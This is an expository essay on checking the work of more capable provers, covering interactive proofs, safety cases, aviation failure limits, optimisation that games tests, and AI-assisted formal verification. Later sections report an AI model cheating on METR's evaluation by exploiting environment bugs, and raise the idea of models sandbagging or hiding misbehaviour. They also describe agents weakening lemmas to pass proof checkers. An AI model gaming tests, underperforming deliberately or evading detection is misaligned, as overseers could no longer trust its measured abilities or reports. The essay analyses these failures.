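The owner can avoid this problem by asking for a margin. Suppose the AI system has to prove that its list shows rust in at most 9 percent of the photographs. If the true share is above 10 percent, more than 1 percent of the list must be wrong, and 200 samples will probably include an error. A bridge with rust in 9.5 percent of the photographs would fail this check although it meets the rule, so the owner gives up some completeness to keep soundness. The margin works because each wrong answer changes the count by only one. A more complicated program would need its own analysis of how much a wrong answer can change the result.

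The prover must also know all 50,000 answers. It could ask the inspector, but then the inspector would do all the work the owner hoped to save. An AI system would more likely predict the inspector's answers. If it predicts 99.9 percent of them correctly, 200 random samples will all match only about 82 percent of the time, so the checker will reject an honest prover nearly one time in five. The predictions therefore have to be much more accurate than the 99 percent that the computation needs. The checker could instead allow a few mismatches and take more samples.

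### Eighty questions instead of 67 million

Guan and colleagues' protocol, published in autumn 2026, also works for robust computations, but uses rewinding instead of the hash. The prover's work grows only in proportion to the length of the computation. After the checker reads the program once, its remaining running time depends mainly on the length of the input and output and on 1/ε.

In the team's test on handwritten digits, the oracle takes six pixels of an image and a candidate digit. It answers whether a weak classifier, like the judge in the 2018 debates, would choose that digit from those pixels alone. The program queries the oracle on many random sets of six pixels and accepts the digit if more than half of the answers are yes.

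For each size, the researchers calculated exactly how many answers would have to change to alter the output. The median tolerance was between 30 and 32 percent, so about 81 percent of the answers favored the winning digit. The checker sampled enough answers to keep the chance of accepting a false output at about one in a trillion.

| Questions in the program | Questions the checker asked (median) | Checker's time compared with running the program | Prover's time compared with running the program |
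|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 times | 4,809 times |
| 65,536 | 76 | 46 times | 117 times |
| 1,048,576 | 76 | 4 times | 65 times |
| 4,194,304 | 76 | 1.17 times | 61 times |
| 16,777,216 | 78 | 0.39 times | 59 times |
| 67,108,864 | 80 | 0.12 times | 59 times |

Checking became faster than rerunning the program only at about seven million questions, because the team had stored the classifier's answers in a table, where each lookup took less than a billionth of a second. If an engineer needed a minute per answer, 76 answers would take a little over an hour and a million would take about two years. When the oracle is slow, the number of questions is the better measure, and checking would save time for much smaller programs.

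The high tolerance also kept the number of questions low. With a tolerance of 1 percent and the same chance of error, the checker would have to ask about 2,800 questions. The researchers chose the first 50 images for which the smallest program gave the right digit and could tolerate at least 12.5 percent wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't show how common such a high tolerance is.

Guan and colleagues point out a more basic limitation. Without a prover, a checker could find out which way a majority leans, or estimate the share of photographs that show rust, by sampling about as many answers as it would need with one. A prover becomes useful when the program does more with the answers, such as feeding 50,000 judgments into a model of how rust spreads or using early answers to decide where to look next. The experiment included no program of that kind.

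### When the judge is wrong

In all these protocols, the oracle's answer is correct by definition. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that the work on debate treats human judgments the same way. In their model, the person checking can make mistakes, and the language model can fail to answer a fair question properly. The checker rejects a claim at the first failed check, so each extra check makes a false claim less likely to get through but gives a true one another chance to be wrongly rejected.

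If the language model answers properly 99.9 percent of the time and the person checks correctly 99.9 percent of the time, a true claim has about a 67 percent chance (0.998²⁰⁰) of passing 200 checks. Splitting a review into smaller checks can help, because a tired reviewer is more likely to compare two numbers correctly than to follow a long proof. But the guarantee depends on error rates that someone has to measure for each task. Zhang and colleagues haven't measured them for people, because their simulations used a second language model as the checker.

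Asking several people and taking the majority answer reduces errors from occasional slips, but not errors they all make. Suppose every inspector has learned to look for rust, but none knows that cracks can spread beneath intact paint. The prover predicts they will approve a cracked beam, the checker asks one of them, and the answers match, so the check passes.

Irving, who now works at the UK AI Security Institute, writes that the complexity models assume the full check would give a safe answer if anyone could run it. The institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) states a similar assumption, that human judges will reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions they judge. The sketch also requires a developer to show that the system can't cause unacceptable outcomes if it makes mistakes at a given low rate. The system's use must therefore be robust to occasional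 mistakes, and approving bridges may not be.

Optimization can make shared errors more harmful. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when developers train AI systems to produce work that reviewers approve, the remaining mistakes will be concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch. It also warns that systems with the same weights and training data may make the same mistakes, so agreement among three AI inspectors could provide little more evidence than the opinion of one.

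### One bad weld in 5,000

Suppose a structure has 5,000 welds and one bad weld can bring it down. The program makes a query about every weld and accepts only if all the answers are "sound". A single wrong answer can change the output, so the computation isn't robust. If just one weld is bad, an inspector who examines 200 at random will miss it 96 percent of the time. To have an 87 percent chance of finding it, which 200 samples gave in the earlier case, the inspector would have to examine more than 4,300 welds.

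Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional slips, but it doesn't make the weld check robust in their sense. If three inspectors judge each weld, the program receives 15,000 answers, and two wrong answers about the bad weld are enough to hide it. That is a smaller fraction than the one in 5,000 needed with one inspector. With more inspectors per weld, the fraction falls toward one in 10,000.

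Redundancy in the structure does help. If the bridge can stand with any 50 of its welds bad, at least 51 must be bad before it falls, and 200 random inspections would miss all the bad ones at most about 12 percent of the time. The program must then check whether the bridge will stand, instead of whether every weld is sound.

A bridge might survive 50 bad welds scattered along its length but fall if all four welds at one joint are bad. It would then tolerate only three bad welds in the worst case, and 200 inspections would miss all four bad ones 85 percent of the time. Four bad welds would rarely end up in the same joint by chance, but a dishonest builder could put them there, so a client who doesn't trust the builder can't rely on how many faults the bridge survives on average.

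A single cause can produce many faults. A contaminated batch of welding rods, for example, might spoil 500 welds, a tenth of the bridge's total. Inspecting 200 welds at random would almost certainly find the problem, since the chance of missing every bad weld is less than one in a billion. But if welders had used the same rods on the spare members, the spares could fail along with the members they back up.

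If a calculation shows that only 100 of the 5,000 welds could each bring down the bridge by failing alone, the client can inspect all 100 and sample the rest. The prover can do this calculation and certify it with an ordinary proof, because the calculation needs no oracle. Chen and colleagues leave open how to turn their intuition about redundancy into a theory, and which realistic tasks are robust enough for their protocols.

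### The simulation, the world and the steel

A proof that a simulation ran correctly doesn't show that the simulator predicts how a real bridge behaves, or that the finished bridge matches the file that went into the simulator, so each of these claims needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The simulator ran as written and reported a sag of 41 mm | An interactive proof, a PCP, or a dispute between two experts who both ran it |
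| A bridge like the one in the file would sag by about 41 mm | Comparison with tests on real structures and materials |
| The finished bridge is like the one in the file | Measurements and inspections of the bridge |

The prover's help makes the first claim easy to check, but errors in the other two can be just as dangerous. Suppose a robot loads parts into a cutting machine, where a stream of coolant washes away the metal chips. If someone bumps the coolant hose, chips may pile up over several hours until the robot can no longer place a part properly. A simulation would show this only if it modeled the chips, the coolant and the bump.

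A client can use commit-and-sample to test a simulator. The prover commits to predictions for 100,000 load cases, and the client picks 200 at random and tries them on a rig. If more than 1 percent of the predictions are wrong, at least one test will probably reveal an error. The tests therefore give good evidence about the simulator's typical accuracy. But the claim that the bridge survives *every* load isn't robust, because a single wrong prediction could hide the load that breaks it. The tests also cover only the loads on the list, and the British code's list didn't include a crowd pushing sideways.

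Real tests also differ from the oracles in the theorems, which give the same answer every time. Two steel samples from the same plate break at slightly different loads, so the checker has to decide how large a difference to allow. A test that destroys the sample can't be repeated on it, and a part that has been loaded a million times may fail the next time. The client can then get a different result from the prover even if both are honest.

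The link between file and bridge is physical too. A hash can show that two files are identical, but it can't show that a bridge matches its drawings. Every proof about the drawings remains valid even if the builder uses a weaker grade of steel than the drawings specify. The closest thing to a commitment is to have the builder finish all the welds before the inspector chooses at random which to examine. If the inspector picks only welds that are easy to reach, the builder can guess which ones to take care over. Nobody can rewind a building site, so a builder who learns what the inspector looks for can use that knowledge on the next bridge.

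### Checks that nobody can write down

These protocols assume that the client can write down the whole check but lacks the computing power to run it. For a bridge, the check would be a program that selects which welds, tests and simulated loads to query, then turns the answers into a verdict. Engineers can write such a program for a familiar kind of bridge because they know how such bridges fail.

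Human checkers may be unable to judge a design that depends on a material or mechanism they don't understand. They could still inspect any part of it and test any sample, but they wouldn't know which questions matter or what the answers should be. Chen and colleagues end their paper with this problem, asking whether any protocol could work for a checker who has no description of the computation, as happens when people train an AI system to do something they can't do themselves.

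## Is there a definite line between pass and fail?

Even if engineers can write down every test and calculation in a check, they still need a rule for accepting or rejecting the design. The definition of a proof system includes such a rule, and a theorem bounds how often it gives the wrong answer. The truss's limits on weight and sag were just as definite.

Real acceptance decisions usually weigh cost, risk and performance against each other. Suppose a town wants a railway bridge that sags by at most 40 mm. One design sags by 39 mm and costs £20 million, and another sags by 41 mm and costs £14 million. The cheaper bridge fails the 40 mm limit, but the town might prefer it and relax the limit. The town could also put a price on sag, so that a computer could score any design. At £1 million per mm the cheaper bridge scores better, and at £4 million per mm the stiffer one does. Setting a price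 restores a definite line, but councillors who disagreed about the bridges are likely to disagree about what the price should be.

British regulators often require risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a standard with no number in it. An operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. An operator clearly has to install a £10,000 barrier that would probably save a life, and clearly doesn't have to spend £1 billion on one that probably wouldn't. For measures in between, somebody has to judge whether the cost is grossly disproportionate.

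### One catastrophe in a billion flight hours

Civil aviation has an unusually precise acceptance rule. The more harm a failure would do, the rarer it must be. The table shows the guideline figures from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which the US Federal Aviation Administration wrote for manufacturers of large airplanes.

| Class of failure | Effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
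|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly with injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | 10⁻⁹ |

The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. They therefore allowed one severe accident from system faults per 10 million hours. Adding up the probabilities of every possible failure was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft's systems could fail catastrophically in at most 100 ways and allowed each a hundredth of the total, or 10⁻⁹ per flight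 hour. An aircraft with 300 such failure conditions could meet the limit on every one and still miss the original target. The FAA keeps the figure because aircraft designed under it have been acceptably safe in service.

The line between pass and fail is less sharp than it appears in the table. The limit is "on the order of" 10⁻⁹, so a calculated probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ can pass. The FAA may allow a higher probability in particular cases, because data on component failures are imprecise.

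A design can also fail even though it meets the numerical limit. In one of the FAA's worked examples, a hidden fault has a 0.4 percent chance of being present, because 1,000 hours can go by before anyone checks for it. If the fault is present, a second failure would cause a catastrophe, and that failure has a 1 in 4 million chance of happening on a 2.5-hour flight. The two would coincide on one flight in a billion, which is within the limit. The design still doesn't comply, because a hidden fault of this kind must have no more than a 0.1 percent chance of being present.

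Other rules set no numerical limit. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is. A calculated probability below 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. For a very simple and conventional system, though, the FAA may accept engineering judgment without calculation.

The calculation also omits some important causes of accidents. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put a probability on crew errors. It accepts that nobody can test every state of a complex system, so for mistakes in design and software it relies on development assurance, which means following disciplined procedures for writing requirements, reviewing designs and testing them. These procedures are stricter where a malfunction would be more dangerous.

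Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, quote an aviation software standard that explains why it sets no limit on the probability of software errors. Its committee had concluded that no available method could estimate that probability with enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini read this as an admission that regulators want a very low failure rate, can't confirm that a system has it, and so certify on other, insufficient grounds.

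### Three billion hours without a failure

The obvious way to confirm a failure rate is to run the system and count the failures. If failures happen at random at an average rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below λ, engineers need a run so long that a system with rate λ would have had at most a 5 percent chance of getting through it. That requires

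t = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ.

For λ = 10⁻⁹, the run must last about 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years. A thousand copies running continuously would take 342 years. If one of them failed, the required total would rise to about 4.7 billion hours. If the engineers then fixed the fault, they would have a new system, and the earlier hours would count fully only if they could be sure the fix had introduced no new fault.

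NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made this argument in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of more than 1.1 million years before failing. Even 10,000 copies running at the same time would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

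They also considered whether engineers could extrapolate from the early bugs, since programs usually become more reliable as programmers remove bugs. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs in the experiment, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

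Real software contains bugs this rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once every 5,000 years of running.

They also ask how much a successful test should change our beliefs. Suppose we know nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. On their analysis, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

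t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and about one chance in a million of running another billion. Anyone who believes after a 1,000-hour test that the failure rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour must have already believed it before the test, for some other reason.

A good record with earlier products is a possible but weak reason. If a development method has succeeded on all n of its previous projects, and we start with no opinion about it, the probability that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For ten successes, that is about 92 percent.

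The requirement isn't excessive. By Littlewood and Strigini's estimate, a system that fails once in a billion hours still has about a 10 percent chance of causing at least one catastrophe in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Those figures imply that the whole fleet flies only about 100 million hours in that time, a thirtieth of what the test needs. Even if the fleet retired without an accident, its record would be too short to show that the system had met the requirement.

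### Critics of the argument

Rob Ashmore of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory thinks engineers should quantify software reliability where they can. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), he argues that quantifying it is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. Engineers who follow a standard that doesn't require this may miss chances to reduce the risk further, which they must take under the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle.

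Butler and Finelli's own figures show that some systems are easier to test. A flight-control computer may process ten inputs a second. If a system instead needed to respond only once a day, and each test took a tenth of a second, engineers could test it to the same standard in 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli warn that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that someone also has to check whether each output is right.

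*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) reviews twenty years of reactions to the 1993 argument. Some engineers rejected any attempt to put probabilities on design faults, because they thought it wasted money and encouraged self-delusion. They wanted better working practices instead. Others used the argument to defend the existing rules. They said that since nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, regulators are right to certify software without that demonstration.

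Littlewood and Strigini answered that these two camps disagree about which practices prevent more accidents, and that probabilities describe how often accidents happen. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what engineers can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system, which could be anything from a few lines of code that shut down a reactor to a network that controls air traffic. Cheaper computers have since let engineers simulate far more hours of operation, but doubts about the simulated surroundings and the program that marks each output right or wrong now limit what those hours can show.

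Engineers can also avoid needing such an extreme number. The 1993 paper mentions British nuclear guidelines under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the formula above, about 30,000 realistic demands without a failure would support a claim of that failure rate. The rest of the plant's safety must then come from separate protection.

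### Safety cases

In many industries, the person who decides whether to accept a system reads a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. For the bridge, the main claim might be that trains can cross safely for 100 years. Supporting claims would cover the loads, the steel, the welds and future inspections, each with its own calculations, test results or records. The owner presents the case, and a regulator looks for gaps and decides whether to accept it.

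This resembles a debate in which the referee examines the weakest step. Theorems about debate bound the chance of a wrong verdict under stated rules, but no theorem bounds that chance for a regulator. The argument may omit a hazard, or the evidence may be weaker than it looks.

Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that they would now put more emphasis on confidence. Nobody knows for certain that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, so a safety case supports a claim together with a degree of confidence in it. Suppose a regulator is 99 percent sure that a system fails once in a billion hours, but thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the analysis is wrong and the system fails once in a thousand hours. The probability of failure in the next hour is then about 0.01 × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁵, which is 10,000 times the claimed figure. Halving the regulator's doubt would halve this probability,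 while making the claim ten times stronger would hardly change it.

A long record of success can make people careless about such doubts. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe, because the type had flown successfully for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

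### Why repeating a test may not help

Repetition works very well in a proof system. With the two truss layouts, each further question halved a lying prover's chance of fooling the checker, because the checker tossed a new coin each time, out of the prover's sight.

Tests on a design have no such guarantee. Suppose a test catches most kinds of fault half of the time, but 1 percent of faulty designs have a fault that it can never catch. The probability that a faulty design passes k tests is then

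0.01 + 0.99 × (1/2)ᵏ.

This is about 50 percent for one test, 1.1 percent for ten and 1.0001 percent for twenty. More tests of the same kind will never bring it below 1 percent. For that, the engineers would need a different kind of test, like the walking crowd that revealed the sway of the Millennium Bridge.

Using several designs doesn't necessarily remove a shared blind spot either. Some engineers hoped to make software ultra-reliable by having separate teams write three versions of a program and taking the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli calculate that, at one run per second, this gives a failure rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, the rate could be as high as about 10⁻² per hour.

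Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each version then fails on 0.1 percent of all inputs. If their failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million, but in this example they do so on one in 10,000.

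Testing the combined system would reveal this only if joint failures were common. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would have about a 92 percent chance of showing no joint failure, and engineers who saw none might conclude that the versions fail independently. They would then estimate the joint failure rate at 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is more than 300 times too low.

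### When the designer searches for a pass

Soundness in a proof system holds against every possible prover, including one that knows the protocol and looks for its weakest point. Engineers usually know only how often a test suite has caught faults in designs by people who were trying to build something that worked.

Suppose a test suite wrongly passes one faulty design in 1,000 and always passes good ones. If half of the designs that engineers submit are good, then 99.9 percent of those that pass are good. But suppose an AI system generates a million designs, only one of which is good, and submits one that passes. About 1,000 faulty designs also pass, so the client has roughly one chance in 1,000 of getting the good one. This happens even though the test's error rate hasn't changed, and the system need not intend to cheat. If the check were an interactive proof with an error below 10⁻²⁷,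 like the one for the 100-part interlock, a million attempts would almost certainly produce no false pass.

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used such a search, a computer version of natural selection, to configure 100 cells of a reprogrammable chip. He scored each candidate by how well it told a low tone from a high one. The winning circuit did this perfectly, without the clock signal that an engineer would normally use. A few cells had no connection through which they could affect the output, but the circuit got worse when Thompson disabled them. It also did worse on another part of the same chip, and it worked reliably only at temperatures close to those during the experiment. Thompson had tested the candidates on one piece of silicon in one room, and the winning circuit depended on the properties of both.

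Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues collected many similar stories from researchers in a paper first circulated in 2018. In one, Robert Feldt used the same kind of search to design controllers for a system that stops landing aircraft. Some controllers scored almost perfectly by applying a braking force that would have destroyed a real plane, because the simulator couldn't store such a large number and recorded a tiny one instead. In another, an automatic software-repair program "fixed" a sorting program by making it return an empty list. The specification had the same gap as the one for sorting truss members.

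Charles Ofria's case is closer to deception, although the simulated organisms he studied were not intelligent. He wanted to eliminate mutations that made them reproduce faster, so he tested each new mutant separately. Because the test was fixed and recognizable, the population evolved to reproduce slowly under test conditions and quickly the rest of the time.

### Three scores for one model

In 2026 this became a practical problem for people who measure AI systems. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, tried to measure the 50 percent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of work by a skilled person, that the model can complete half of the time. The model often scored points by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. METR calls this cheating and detected it more often than in any other public model it had tested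 with the same setup.

| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The test suite already had few long tasks, with only 5 of its 228 taking 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

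METR still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this mostly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, so the decision looked more like a regulator's judgment than a test result. METR also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the right to review the post and could have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information.

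METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehavior was so visible, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. A better result would be ambiguous, and METR says that determining whether the model had improved or was hiding its misbehavior would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

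Tests can also reject correct work. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems on which automatic tests decide whether a model's solution is right. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems and found that at least 82 of them (59.4 percent) had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had chosen problems that models often failed, so the share in the whole set may be lower. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A model may therefore pass a flawed test because it has learned what that test expects, while a better programmer fails it. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

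### Setting the bar higher than necessary

A client can deal with an uncertain line between pass and fail by requiring a safety margin, as in Christiano's example of asking for a taller pile of sand. Suppose a bridge may sag by at most 40 mm and the measurement can be wrong by up to 2 mm. If the client accepts only bridges with a measured sag of 38 mm or less, every accepted bridge complies, and nobody has to decide whether a sag of 40.1 mm is really worse than one of 39.9 mm.

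This works because sag changes gradually. Littlewood and Strigini note that engineers can build in a margin when they know which stress matters and a little more of it makes things only a little worse. Some structures change more suddenly, like the footbridge that swayed only once the crowd was large enough. A margin still helps there, because engineers who know that crowds cause the sway can test the bridge with twice the expected number of people. Before they knew that crowds could cause it, they might have doubled every load in the code and still missed the problem.

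Software usually has no such stress to increase. The processor instruction that CompCert got wrong could hold 32,767 but not 32,768, so passing a test with the first number doesn't show that the second will work. Littlewood and Strigini regard running a program at twice its normal workload as a way to find faults, not as evidence of how reliable the program is.

A stricter limit on a failure rate is also harder to check. A client who wants to be safely below 10⁻⁹ might ask for 10⁻¹⁰, but the test would then take 30 billion hours instead of 3 billion.

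Optimization reduces the protection a margin gives. When engineers design bridges with several goals in mind, few designs lie exactly at the limit. A system that searches for the lightest bridge with a measured sag of at most 38 mm will produce designs that measure almost exactly 38 mm, so nearly every one is borderline. It will also favor designs whose measured sag is less than their true sag, since those can use less steel. The margin must therefore cover the largest error the search can find, rather than only typical ones.

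For some decisions, people can be cautious without settling what the right score is. Suppose a company must add safeguards to any model with a time horizon above 100 hours. If evaluators count cheating as success, GPT-5.6 Sol gets the safeguards, and at worst the company pays for some it didn't need. But this works only if models don't score below their real ability. A model that deliberately did badly on the long tasks would stay under 100 hours however evaluators counted cheating.

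## Can engineers demand designs that are cheap to check?

A client that can't tell whether a design is safe can send it back, as Christiano advised. The client can also announce in advance which designs it will consider. It might require every design to come with an argument that a simple checker can confirm, or to belong to a class that engineers already know how to analyze. The designer, who is more capable, then does most of the work. Either way, the client loses some good designs.

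### Code that carries its own proof

An operating system's kernel has full control of the computer, so a faulty program running inside it can do almost any damage. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, showed how a kernel can safely run code from a stranger. In their method, called proof-carrying code, the kernel's designers publish a safety policy, and the stranger attaches a proof that the code obeys it.

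In a simplified version of one of their examples, the kernel stores a tag and a piece of data for each user. A user's program may always read its tag, but may change the data only if the tag isn't zero. Suppose a user submits this program:

1. Read the tag.
2. If the tag is zero, stop.
3. Change the data.

The kernel works backward through the program to find what must be true for every step to be allowed. Because of step 2, step 3 needs permission to change the data only when the tag isn't zero. Step 1 needs permission to read the tag. The policy grants exactly these permissions, so the proof is trivial. Without step 2, the program would need permission to change the data whatever the tag was. The policy doesn't grant that, so no valid proof would exist.

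The kernel derives the condition from the code it received, which stops a dishonest user from attaching a proof about a different program. If somebody tampers with the code and the proof still passes, the altered code is safe too.

Necula and Lee tried this on four packet filters, small programs that pick out the network messages a user wants. The filters had between 8 and 47 instructions, and checking each proof took between 0.8 and 2.4 milliseconds. The checker was about five pages of C. Once approved, the filters needed no further checks and ran about ten times as fast as filters on a standard system that checked them as they ran. One filter had saved as much time as its proof check took after 1,200 messages, or about a second of traffic on a busy network.

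The policy covered only which memory a filter could use and whether it would finish. A filter that picked out the wrong messages would still pass. The four filters also had no loops. Necula's 1997 paper *Proof-Carrying Code* applied the method to a program with a loop, but the producer had to supply a loop invariant.

When a proof is too hard to find, the producer can add a test to the program, such as a check that an address is in range. This slows the program down but makes the proof easier. An engineer can likewise change a design to make it easier to prove safe.

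### A kernel built to be proved

The developers of seL4 did this on a large scale. seL4 is a microkernel, which does as little as possible and leaves jobs such as running the disk to ordinary programs. It has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues proved in *seL4* (2009) that the C code does only what an abstract specification allows. So if the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes and every request to it eventually finishes.

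Those assumptions cover the compiler, the assembly code, the code that starts the machine, the processor and cache management. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, puts the verified part at 7,500 lines of C. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues later extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs, so users no longer had to trust the compiler. They also proved that the kernel enforces its rules about which programs may access what.

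The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years and is about 200,000 lines long. Eleven of those person-years went into work specific to seL4, and the rest mostly into tools. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Klein and colleagues expected that a similar proof for a new kernel would take about six person-years.

The kernel's developers restricted its design to make the proof manageable. Programs that can interrupt each other are much harder to reason about, so the kernel ran on a single processor and kept interrupts mostly disabled. The first stage of the proof led to about 500 changes in the specifications, roughly half to fix bugs and the rest to make the proof easier. The second stage found 144 defects in the C code, after testing and ordinary use had found 16.

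These restrictions slowed the kernel only slightly. Passing a message took 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for a related kernel that used hand-written assembly code. The 2009 proof did not cover the fast version of this operation, but the later proof did.

### When AI writes the proof

Few projects could put nine times as much effort into a proof as into the program. Recent work by AI systems suggests that this ratio is falling quickly. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel.

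| | seL4 (2009) | xv6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Proof | About 200,000 lines | About 1.6 million lines |
| Effort | About 20 person-years, including tools | 102 days for two authors with AI agents, including a new framework |
| Processor cores | One | Eight |
| Processor | Assumed to behave as the C code expects | Described by a detailed official model |

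If only the two authors worked on the project, their 102 days come to less than seven person-months. The comparison with seL4 isn't quite fair, because they could build on Iris, a framework for reasoning about concurrent programs that other researchers had developed over a decade. xv6 is also a teaching system, whereas Klein and colleagues built seL4 for practical use.

The proof for xv6 is eight times as long, but software checks it. More importantly, xv6's developers did not design it for verification. It runs on several cores with interrupts enabled, which seL4's designers avoided. Proofs that take less work may therefore let engineers keep designs they would once have simplified.

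The theorem is still limited. One part of it says that if a user types "echo hello world", the only possible output is "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. A machine that printed nothing would also satisfy this, so the system was run to confirm that it produces output. The theorem also doesn't show that one program's data can't leak to another.

People also did much of the work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the intermediate layers and helped specify what each had to do, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an expert similarly describes acting as project manager for an AI system that could complete many proof steps by itself.

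AI systems are most reliable when somebody has already stated what to prove. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes a system that proved up to 77.6 percent of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), Kan, Kan and Ertel removed the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris and had Claude Opus 4.7 write new ones, which it did for every lemma in about 380 hours of model time. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) found that Claude Opus 4.5 could prove most individual functions correct, but found no evidence that models could break a whole project's goal into the right smaller specifications.

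Kan and colleagues warn that an agent free to edit a file can pass the proof checker by deleting or weakening the lemma it was supposed to prove. Their software therefore also checks that the original statement is still in the file.

The price in dollars is less certain. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (Xu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that proving seL4's 70,000 to 140,000 goals with AI would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million. Nobody has measured this cost; the estimate is the number of goals multiplied by $12.60, the average cost per problem that another agent's developers had reported on other benchmarks. At $150,000 per person-year, the original 20 person-years would have cost $3 million, so the estimated saving is fairly modest. The paper's own agent cost 2.3 to 4.7 times less than a rival on problems that both solved, so prices may fall further.

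AI can also help with correct-by-construction design, in which software generates a design that is guaranteed to match its specification. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) reports that he directed a group of AI agents to produce a small processor and send it for manufacture within five weeks. Of the 902 flip-flops in the version submitted on August 10, 288 came from designs that Lean had checked, and AI agents wrote the hardware code for the other 614. Lean couldn't check whether the final circuit matched the generated code, so separate software compared them. This is one specialist's account of his own project, and the proofs do not cover the physics of the chip.

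### Checking one part at a time

A contract between components states what each one guarantees and what it assumes about the others. If every assumption follows from some other component's guarantee, engineers can check the components separately. Ten components with 1,000 states each can have 10³⁰ combined states, but checking them separately involves only 10,000. The proof for xv6 works this way, covering one function, core or device at a time.

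An unstated assumption can defeat this method. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch in June 1996. Its navigation software came from Ariane 4, on which a number related to horizontal speed had always fitted into 16 bits. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, the number became too large, and the navigation units shut down. Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Bertrand Meyer argued in 1997 that the software should have included this limit as a written assumption. Engineers would then have needed to check the limit against Ariane 5's flight path, which the requirements for the navigation units omitted.

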